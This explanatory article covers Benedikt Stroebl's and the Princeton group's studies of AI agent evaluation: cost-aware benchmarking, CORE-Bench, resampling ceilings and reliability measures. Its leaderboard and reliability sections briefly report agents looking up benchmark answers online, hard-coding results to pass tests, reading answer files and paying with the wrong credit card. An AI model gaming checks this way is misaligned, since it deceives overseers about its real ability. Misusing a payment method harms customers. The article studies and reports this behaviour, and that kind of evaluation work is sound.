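# Benedikt Stroebl's agent evaluations and the Princeton case for gradual AI progress

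## Who is Benedikt Stroebl, and what does the Princeton group argue about AI progress?

Benedikt Stroebl is an AI researcher and company founder. As a doctoral student at Princeton University, he studied how to test AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them complete tasks by taking actions such as running code or browsing the web. His adviser was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Stroebl wrote four papers with Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at the center. Narayanan and Kapoor are better known for their broader argument that AI will change society gradually, over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, however fast the models improve.

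The studies come from the same small group as the argument, but they are not proof of it. Stroebl did not write the essay that makes the argument, and its notes cite none of his papers.

### Career and papers

Stroebl took a bachelor's degree at the Technical University of Munich and a master's at the Hertie School in Berlin before he moved to Princeton. An early student profile, Princeton SPIA's *Benedikt Ströbl*, lists him in a policy program and describes his interest in how online platforms affect public information. He had already spent a summer working on misinformation at the Oxford Internet Institute. His later research page lists rigorous evaluation of AI agents as his first interest and the use of AI research in policymaking as his second.

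In 2025 he co-founded Rid with Veniamin Veselovsky, whom he met when both were doctoral students at Princeton. The startup investor Y Combinator's *Rid* page lists it as a two-person San Francisco company in the summer 2025 batch. Rid sells people's used goods for them. The owner texts a photo, and AI agents research the item, list it on marketplaces, answer questions and haggle with buyers. Rid then arranges the pickup. The service launched on August 11, 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Rid* (2025), at first only in the San Francisco Bay Area.

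Four of his papers matter here, and his part in them varies:

- Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, examined how researchers test agents and argued that they should count cost as well as accuracy. Stroebl and Kapoor are joint first authors.
- CORE-Bench (2024) is a set of tasks in which an agent must reproduce the computational results of published scientific papers. Stroebl is fourth of five authors.
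- Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model can catch up with a strong one by trying again and again. This is the one he led.
- Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built shared software for running agent tests and published the results. Stroebl comes second in a list of 31 names, with an asterisk that only he and Kapoor carry.

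ML Anthology's *Stroebl, Benedikt* entry lists three other papers, all from 2025, on the risks of hacking agents, safety problems in agents that retrieve information, and generating varied data with language models. They are peripheral to the debate about AI progress.

Several works that readers might associate with Stroebl are by other people. Narayanan and Kapoor alone wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about what AI can do, what it can't, and how to tell the difference, and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the group's large study of agent reliability, has six authors, and Stroebl is not one of them.

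### Agents, benchmarks and verifiers in one example

Suppose a booking office needs a small program that checks whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, 1900 was not, and 2100 will not be.

A language model can write this program in a single reply, but somebody still has to paste the code into a file, run it, read the error message and ask for a correction. A model that can do all of this itself is an agent. *AI Agents That Matter* treats this as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it works in a more complicated setting, if it needs less supervision, or if the model itself decides which tool to use and what to do next. The older textbook definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, would include a thermostat. An agent that is told only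 "our calendar keeps going wrong in February" and has to find the faulty file itself is more agentic than one that is told to write a single function.

Before trusting the program, the office would try it on a few years whose answers it knows, such as 2022 and 2023, which should return "no", and 2024 and 2000, which should return "yes". Programmers call such checks unit tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. HumanEval, a benchmark that recurs in Stroebl's work, contains 164 short programming problems, each with its own unit tests. A model's single-sample accuracy is the share of problems it solves with one attempt at each.

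The tests can also help while the model is still working. Suppose the model's first program treats every century year as an ordinary year. It gets 2000 wrong, so the tests reject it. A simple loop then prompts the model for new programs until one passes. This is resampling, and the tests now act as a verifier, the check that accepts or rejects an answer. Resampling is one kind of inference scaling, which means using more computation when answering, rather than during training, to get better answers.

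Now suppose the second program returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. It passes all four tests, but it is wrong about 2100, which is not a leap year. Stroebl and colleagues call this a false positive: an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. Allowing a thousand more attempts would not help, because the loop has already stopped. The four tests cannot distinguish this program from a correct one, though adding 1900 to them would fix that.

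How serious this is depends on the verifier. In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows, so an accepted proof is correct and resampling can continue as long as the budget allows. Incorrect code, however, can pass unit tests. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, is less harmful in either setting because the model can produce another one.

### The thesis of "AI as Normal Technology"

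The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a worldview that describes present AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. They contrast this with the view of AI as an approaching superintelligence, a highly autonomous entity that would remake the world largely by itself.

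Their first move is to pull apart several things that talk of "AI progress" tends to run together. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use one, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, which may require firms to reorganize and legislatures to change the law. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sets out the stages with a running example, a suitable measure for each, and the things that slow it down:

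| Stage | Example | Suitable measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much users gain | The last stretch of product work; reliability lagging behind capability |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
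| Adaptation | Extreme personalization of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks appear only in the top row. A jump in scores is evidence about methods, but on this account it is little evidence about whether a hospital or law firm will work differently next year.

The essay's case that the lower rows should take decades rests partly on history. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, it recounts that electric power brought factories little productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers, which took much trial and error across many industries.

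Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because some errors are hard to find in advance. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

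The same problem also affects product development, as self-driving cars show. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Cars also improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but each round has to be safe enough for real roads, and the process took more than two decades. The Princeton group uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for cases where a system can do a task some of the time, long before it can be trusted to do it unsupervised. The group describes this gap as a major barrier to useful agents, even for modest jobs like booking travel.

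They also dispute that people are taking up AI unusually fast. One survey made headlines by finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the same study estimated that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This is a fair point about what "adoption" means, but a single survey from less than two years after ChatGPT appeared can't show much about how fast use is growing. They acknowledge that their historical argument has a weakness too. It assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for the old patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The history of electric motors won't persuade someone who thinks AI can do much of the reorganizing itself, because that person will reject the assumption.

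### What "normal" does not mean

The title has caused some confusion. "Normal" does not mean minor or predictable here. The essay puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in its first few lines. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite the spread of AI companions as a social effect that surprised most observers, and say that nobody can tell what AI's social effects will be in three to five years. They would have preferred to call the essay "AI as Technology", but thought that title would not signal their disagreement with the superintelligence view.

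Narayanan and Kapoor write that their timelines are slow because AI's impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", not because AI is about to stop improving. They were puzzled when interest in the essay surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. They argued that neither one weak product nor one breakthrough should change whether people accept their view.

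The guide also announced that their newsletter, then named *AI Snake Oil* after the book, would take the essay's name and shift its focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. A second book should follow in 2027. By October 2026 the argument was prominent enough for *The New York Times* to run a long interview with Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). A month later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The founders call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still place the bottleneck in the speed of human and organizational change.

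### Where test results could bear on the thesis

The Princeton group's argument is meant to hold even if the technology advances rapidly, so it is hard to refute or support with a benchmark score. Studies like Stroebl's could still make a difference on two points.

One question is whether scores reflect useful ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay holds that the easier a task is to score automatically, the less it tends to resemble professional work. GPT-4 reportedly reached the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and drafting a legal filing has no answer key. For agents, at least, researchers can test much of this by checking whether an agent took a shortcut to its score, what the score cost, and whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. The essay's source for the capability-reliability gap in agents is a 2024 newsletter post,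 AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, so the agent studies can add evidence that the essay did not use. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a link between agent evaluation and their argument. In 2025 they planned to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system for agents capable of transforming a given field, while cautioning that capability alone might not be sufficient to transform it.

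The other point is whether more computation can keep raising ability. The essay lists inference scaling among the newer approaches that still run into limits of computation and cost. If a cheap model could match an expensive one by retrying, those limits would matter less wherever a verifier existed. The resampling paper examines this possibility, but it bears only indirectly on the larger thesis. A ceiling on resampling would slow one route to better methods, which are in the top row of Narayanan's table, while the case for decades of diffusion rests on the rows below.

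## What did the agent evaluations find about cost and reliability?

In 2024 the Princeton group found that simple retrying matched the best published coding agents at a fraction of their cost. Its later studies found that agents have become much more accurate but only somewhat more reliable. However, agents solved CORE-Bench, the group's own test of reproducing scientific results, about 15 months after its release.

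### Simple retries against complex agents

Language models rarely give the same answer twice, so a developer can often raise an agent's score just by calling the model more times. If a leaderboard lists only accuracy, readers can't tell whether a higher score came from a better design or from spending more on model calls. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues checked how much this mattered on the HumanEval programming problems.

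They reran three published agents. When a program fails a test, LDB tries to debug it, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion prompts the model to work out what went wrong before it writes another. The comparison was with three baselines that need almost no design:

- Retry: call GPT-4 up to five times, until a program passes the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the model's temperature, a setting for how random its output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
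- Escalation: start with a small, cheap model and switch to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

A separate set of tests then determines the score. The table gives averages over five runs, and each cost covers all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
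| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB with GPT-4 was no more accurate than warming and cost more than twice as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than a single GPT-4 attempt. However, the LDB version that debugs with GPT-3.5 cost slightly less than warming and scored only about two points lower. The results were similar with older versions of the models, which were less likely to have seen the HumanEval problems in training.

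The researchers who proposed planning and debugging methods had not tested the simple alternatives, so nobody had established that planning and debugging caused the gains on HumanEval. These methods may still be useful, and they may help more on harder problems, since HumanEval is easy. In the 2025 journal version, Kapoor and colleagues added that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, had outperformed the older GPT-4o equipped with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the extra computation.

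The escalation baseline scored below a single GPT-4 attempt because wrong programs from the cheap models sometimes passed the example tests. The resampling paper later examined this problem in detail.

### Putting accuracy and cost on one chart

Suppose agent A solves 70% of a benchmark for $1, agent B solves 90% for $5, and agent C solves 75% for $4. A developer who sends a random half of the tasks to A and the rest to B would solve 80% for $3, which is more accurate and cheaper than C. The accuracy-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the line through the agents that no other agent or mixture beats in this way. Here it runs through A and B, with C below it. On HumanEval, a single GPT-4 attempt is also below the frontier, because a mixture of escalation and warming would solve about 91% of the problems for the same $1.93.

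Developers who measure an agent's cost can also design the agent to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. DSPy, a tool for building agents, raises accuracy by putting up to eight worked examples in every prompt, and the developer pays for those examples each time the agent runs. Kapoor's team instead searched for prompts and settings that kept accuracy high with as little example text as possible.

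With GPT-3.5, this joint optimization cut the running cost by 53%, from about 38 cents per 100 questions to 17. The agent found all the right documents for 51% of questions, compared with 47% and 50% for the two standard DSPy versions. With Llama-3-70B, the cost fell by 41% and accuracy fell from 62% to 60%. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings recovered after about 1,350 questions. The method needed no new model, but it was tested on only 200 questions from one benchmark.

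The cost measured on a benchmark can also differ from what a user would pay. NovelQA tests whether a system can answer questions about whole novels, and it asks all the questions about a book at once. Retrieving only the relevant passages cost about half as much as feeding the entire novel to the model, and both methods had an accuracy of 68%. But readers usually ask one question at a time. Retrieval would then be more than 20 times cheaper, because without it the model would have to process the whole book again for each question.

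### Missing holdouts and irreproducible results

Developers can tune an agent to a benchmark without making it better at the underlying job. The usual protection is a holdout, a set of tasks they can't see while building the agent. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the more general the agent is meant to be, the more the holdout should differ from the public tasks. An agent for booking flights needs a holdout with changed websites, while an agent for the whole web needs one with entirely new kinds of task.

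Few benchmarks met this standard. In the 2024 survey, 5 of 17 benchmarks had or planned a suitable holdout, while 7 had no holdout and no stated plan to add one. The journal version expanded the survey to 33 benchmarks, of which 8 met the standard and 17 had no holdout or plan for one.

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of popular websites. Its top agent in 2024, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks, such as adding a particular ending to a web address to reach a user's Reddit profile. That was sensible because they wanted to combine known procedures, but the score would mislead a company that wanted an agent for unfamiliar sites.

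Other scores were hard to reproduce. The developers of LATS and STeP both counted some wrong answers as correct and left out some tasks. Many published accuracies were higher than the best of the Princeton group's five attempts to reproduce them. Cost made such errors harder to catch. One full run of a coding agent on the benchmark SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, so few researchers ran their tests several times or reported error bars.

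### CORE-Bench, from 20% to solved

The group designed CORE-Bench to resemble real scientific work. Its project page, *SAgE*, lists 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Each paper supplies a task at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent receives only the paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

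The top accuracy on CORE-Bench was around 20% when the group built the benchmark. The best reported result from 2024 was 38%, for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 24% using OpenAI's o1-mini, under a $4 limit. Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51%. On December 3, 2025, Kapoor (2025) declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

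Much of the final jump came from changes outside the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the group's own scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around a model). The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also found grading errors. The group accepted eight answers that its software had wrongly rejected and dropped one task whose data had disappeared from the web, which brought the score to 95%.

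So the Princeton group's own test had badly underestimated a model. The group's earlier work had mostly warned about inflated scores, but a poor scaffold and strict grading can also make scores too low. Kapoor noted that reproducing research in practice may still be harder than the benchmark, which excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run and requires only some of a paper's results.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, checked whether shortcuts could explain the high scores. In the logs, they found errors in 15 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, such as answers already present in a file. The best agent scored 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks, and two agents scored 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. The high scores therefore persisted after the corrections and in new fields, although the sets are small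 and the true success rate behind a perfect score on 19 tasks could be as low as 83%.

The same researchers ran a small randomized experiment with people reproducing 20 papers. Working with an agent cut the time by more than half. This probably understates the benefit, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with an agent finished in time.

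### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The group built the leaderboard to address the problems it had found in agent evaluations in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues wrote software that runs many agents in parallel under the same conditions and records the cost of each run. In 2025 they reported 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000.

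Higher spending often did little to improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold differed in accuracy by two percentage points, but one cost $1,577 and the other $171.

The best-known result is about reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends thinking before it acts. The paper's abstract mentions "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the detailed result is weaker, since more effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The result is evidence against paying for more reasoning by default, but it isn't evidence that reasoning is generally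 harmful.

The group also used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search agents' logs, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had searched online for benchmark answers, and on one benchmark they found them in eight cases. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. An agent that does this gets the same accuracy score of zero as one that stops and says it can't finish, though the difference would matter a lot to a customer.

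Some of the faults lay in the evaluation setup rather than the agents. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The group also had to discard its results for one scaffold after finding that the scaffold's prompts contained test examples.

### Measuring reliability

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the February 2026 study without Stroebl, Rabanser and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions:

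- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes when a tool fails, data arrive in a new format or a user rephrases a request.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

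They average the first three into an overall score. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide rare disasters.

Consistency needs its own measure because two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose a refund agent has an 80% chance of handling any request correctly, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries at the same request, written pass@5, is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The chance that it succeeds all five times, written pass^5, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Suppose a second agent always handles four kinds of request correctly and always fails on a fifth, equally common kind. Its average is also 80%, but so are its pass@5 and its pass^5. A company could send the fifth kind to a person and leave the rest to the second agent. It couldn't do that with the first agent, which might fail on any request.

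The difference between the two measures is the capability-reliability gap, which is 67 percentage points for the first agent and zero for the second. The study calculates a similar measure, its consistency score, for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. The first agent would score 0.36 and the second 1.

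The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The two benchmarks were GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some parts of reliability did improve, as newer models broke fewer rules and their confidence matched their success rates much better, but agents that could do a task still often did not succeed on every run.

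The group's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), covers four models released after the original study: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable. The dashboard has no results for later models.

It also describes two corrections. The February formula had given a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. Four outside readers noticed the error. The group also found and blocked three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including through a file in their own working directory. The general trend held after both corrections.

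There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the overall score. Robustness was already above 0.9 for most of the 15 models, so a third of the average had little room to rise. Predictability varied considerably, from 0.43 to 0.84. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had one of the higher scores for consistent outcomes because failing every time counts as consistent.

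Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work and that they used one scaffold for each. Using one scaffold is a serious limit, because a new scaffold nearly doubled a model's score on CORE-Bench. On τ-bench they could use only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, arguing that this is true of a perfect model but that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

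CORE-Bench partly tests that reply, since agents are close to perfect on it. Nadgir and colleagues repeated the corrected benchmark with five OpenAI models and found that the most accurate model was also the most consistent. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. On this evidence, some kinds of reliability come with accuracy, but users still couldn't tell from an agent's confidence which answers to check.

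### What falling prices change

The dollar figures from 2024 are now badly out of date. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

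If Epoch's rate of price decline applied to HumanEval, the $2.45 warming run of April 2024 would cost about a quarter of a cent in December 2026, and the $134.50 LATS run about 14 cents. Few developers would care about either sum, but LATS would still cost 55 times as much as warming for a lower score, and that ratio would matter over millions of tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a change in GPT-4's price would not change the ratios, because nearly all the costs they compared came from calls to GPT-4.

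Cheaper models don't necessarily lead to smaller bills, because developers can spend the savings on harder tasks and longer runs. In 2025 the group left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because it expected the test to cost about $20,000. Newer models can also cost less and score higher on the same benchmark, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss the savings. On CORE-Bench, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, Opus 4.5 cost $87 and scored 78%, while the older Opus 4.1 cost $332 and scored 42%.

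Reporting cost is also scientifically useful at any price, because it helps distinguish a better method from more attempts. But price changes make old comparisons hard to interpret. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. *AI Agents That Matter* proposes publishing token counts alongside dollar figures so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

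## Can a weaker model match a stronger one by trying repeatedly?

Sometimes it can, but if the verifier that checks its answers lets some wrong ones through, accuracy has a ceiling that more attempts can't raise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan derived this ceiling and measured it on short programming problems. They posted the paper in November 2024 as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026 as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Later work by other groups supports the basic result but also shows that using computation to check answers, rather than to produce more of them, can raise the ceiling.

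### The hope behind repeated sampling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much a weak model could gain from repeated attempts alone. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and found that it kept rising over thousands of attempts.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also save money, since five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

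Coverage is only useful if someone can tell which attempt is right. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown's team tried to pick the right answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate with any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

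Brown and colleagues also warned that software tests can be faulty. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. But they used the same tests to select and score programs on the coding benchmarks, so a wrong program that passed would count as a success. The Princeton group set out to measure how often that happens.

### Why more attempts can't remove the ceiling

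Suppose a weak model retries until its answer passes the verifier. The final answer is then always one that passed, so its chance of being right is the chance that a passing answer is right. More attempts make it likelier that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer any more trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues therefore compare two quantities:

P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct | its answer passes the verifier)

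The left side is the strong model's single-sample accuracy. If it is larger than the right side, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many times it tries.

This follows almost directly from the definitions. It also means that a sufficiently accurate model will beat any ceiling below 100%. In practice, it matters how low the ceiling is for real models and tests, and finding that out takes an experiment.

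### What the experiments found

The experiment needed two sets of tests for each problem. The original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another benchmark of simple Python tasks, served as the verifier. Stroebl's team then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether the programs that passed were correct. The team usually collected 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. After they removed tasks with suspected faults in the tests, 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks remained. The models ranged from small open ones such as Code Llama 7B to GPT-4o.

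Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many times they tried. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

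Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks. But much the same pattern would appear if weaker models just made more errors, even if those errors were no subtler. Suppose a verifier passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If a model is right 90 times out of 100, the verifier passes those 90 programs and 2.5 wrong ones, so 97% of what passes is correct. If a model is right 30 times out of 100, the verifier passes 30 correct programs and 17.5 wrong ones, so only 63% is correct.

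The group also read ten of the false positives. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words but dropped the duplicates. Some cases are more debatable. For one task, the extended tests require an empty list when the input is empty, and a program failed because it raised an error instead. The researchers expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but they did not test this.

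Stroebl's team also asked models to follow style rules on variable names, line length and comments. False positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and measure, which matters to anyone who has to maintain the code. The difference may partly reflect task difficulty, since harder tasks produce more of the false positives.

### A worked example with Llama 3.1 8B

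The paper's appendix contains a simple model that shows how the ceiling arises. It divides tasks into easy and hard ones, and its values come from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time.
- The verifier accepts every correct answer (a completeness of 1) and rejects 75% of wrong ones (a soundness of 0.75).

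A single attempt is right with probability 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13, or about 56%. It is a false positive with probability 0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87), or about 11%. In the remaining 33% of cases, the verifier rejects the answer and the model tries again.

The second attempt is much less likely to succeed than the first, although the model hasn't changed. In a set of 100 tasks, 58 might be easy and 42 hard. The verifier rejects the first answer on about 6 of the easy tasks and 27 of the hard ones. A task that reaches a second attempt therefore has an 83% chance of being hard, and after another rejection the chance is 97%. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, which the model usually gets wrong.

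| | Correct, if reached | False positive, if reached | Total correct | Total false positives | Correct minus false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 44.9 |
| Attempt 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 47.2 |
| Attempt 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 46.1 |
| Unlimited | – | – | 71.6% | 28.4% | 43.2 |

Unlimited attempts raise accuracy from about 56% to about 72%. This is a large gain, but a model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first attempt is still more accurate.

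The right-hand side of the inequality has to be calculated for each task and then averaged over the tasks. In the example, pooling all the first attempts that passed would give about 84% correct, which is well above the true ceiling. The pooled figure is too high because retrying produces an accepted answer for every task, including the hard ones, where only 37% of accepted answers are correct.

### When to stop trying

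The number of correct answers in the table never falls as attempts increase, because the model tries again only if the verifier has rejected every earlier answer. Another attempt can add a correct answer but can't replace one already accepted. If computation is free and a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, there is no reason to stop before the verifier accepts an answer.

A wrong answer is often worse than no answer, because somebody may install the faulty program. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the last column of the table gives the net benefit per 100 tasks, and it is best to stop after two attempts. The third attempt is more likely to add a false positive than a correct answer, and unlimited attempts do worse than a single one. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, the model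 shouldn't attempt the task at all. If the harm is less than about 0.6 of the benefit, each further attempt still helps on average, so even in this calculation the best number of attempts isn't always finite.

Equation 5 in the appendix contains a slip. It should weight the value of attempt *k* by the chance that the process gets that far, which here is 0.58 × 0.0975^(*k*−1) + 0.42 × 0.6525^(*k*−1). The starting shares of easy and hard tasks are 0.58 and 0.42, and the chances that the verifier rejects an answer to them are 0.0975 and 0.6525. The printed equation replaces the starting shares with the updated beliefs after the rejections, which gives the second attempt a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.33. The best stopping point stays the same, because the weight is always positive and can't turn a gain into a loss.

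Stroebl's team also measured the best number of attempts directly, by replaying 200 real programs per task in 1,000 random orders. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With smaller penalties, the results varied more. The false positive rate rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which made many more attempts worthwhile for them. The researchers could not explain the difference.

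The summary of this result became firmer between versions. The 2024 abstract puts the best number of attempts below 10 "under realistic assumptions", while the ICLR abstract by Stroebl and colleagues says it is "often fewer than 10". But the best number depends largely on how much harm false positives do, and the paper has no evidence on that from any real deployment.

### How far the result reaches

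The ceiling applies to any fixed verifier that accepts some wrong answers, but the measured values come from a narrow setting. The strongest model was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best systems, and the tasks were short functions rather than changes to large programs. People had written the tests, but developers often have no such tests and would have to get a model to write them. Those tests could accept more wrong programs or reject correct ones.

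The models also all shared one verifier on each benchmark, so the experiments can't show how the ceiling moves as the tests improve. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) includes a design for studying this, which compares verifiers of different strengths on programming problems, including artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the result also weakens the claim in the group's earlier paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, that simple retries are a cheap way to raise accuracy on HumanEval. That paper's comparison of retries with complicated agents may hold up better, since those agents also relied on tests.

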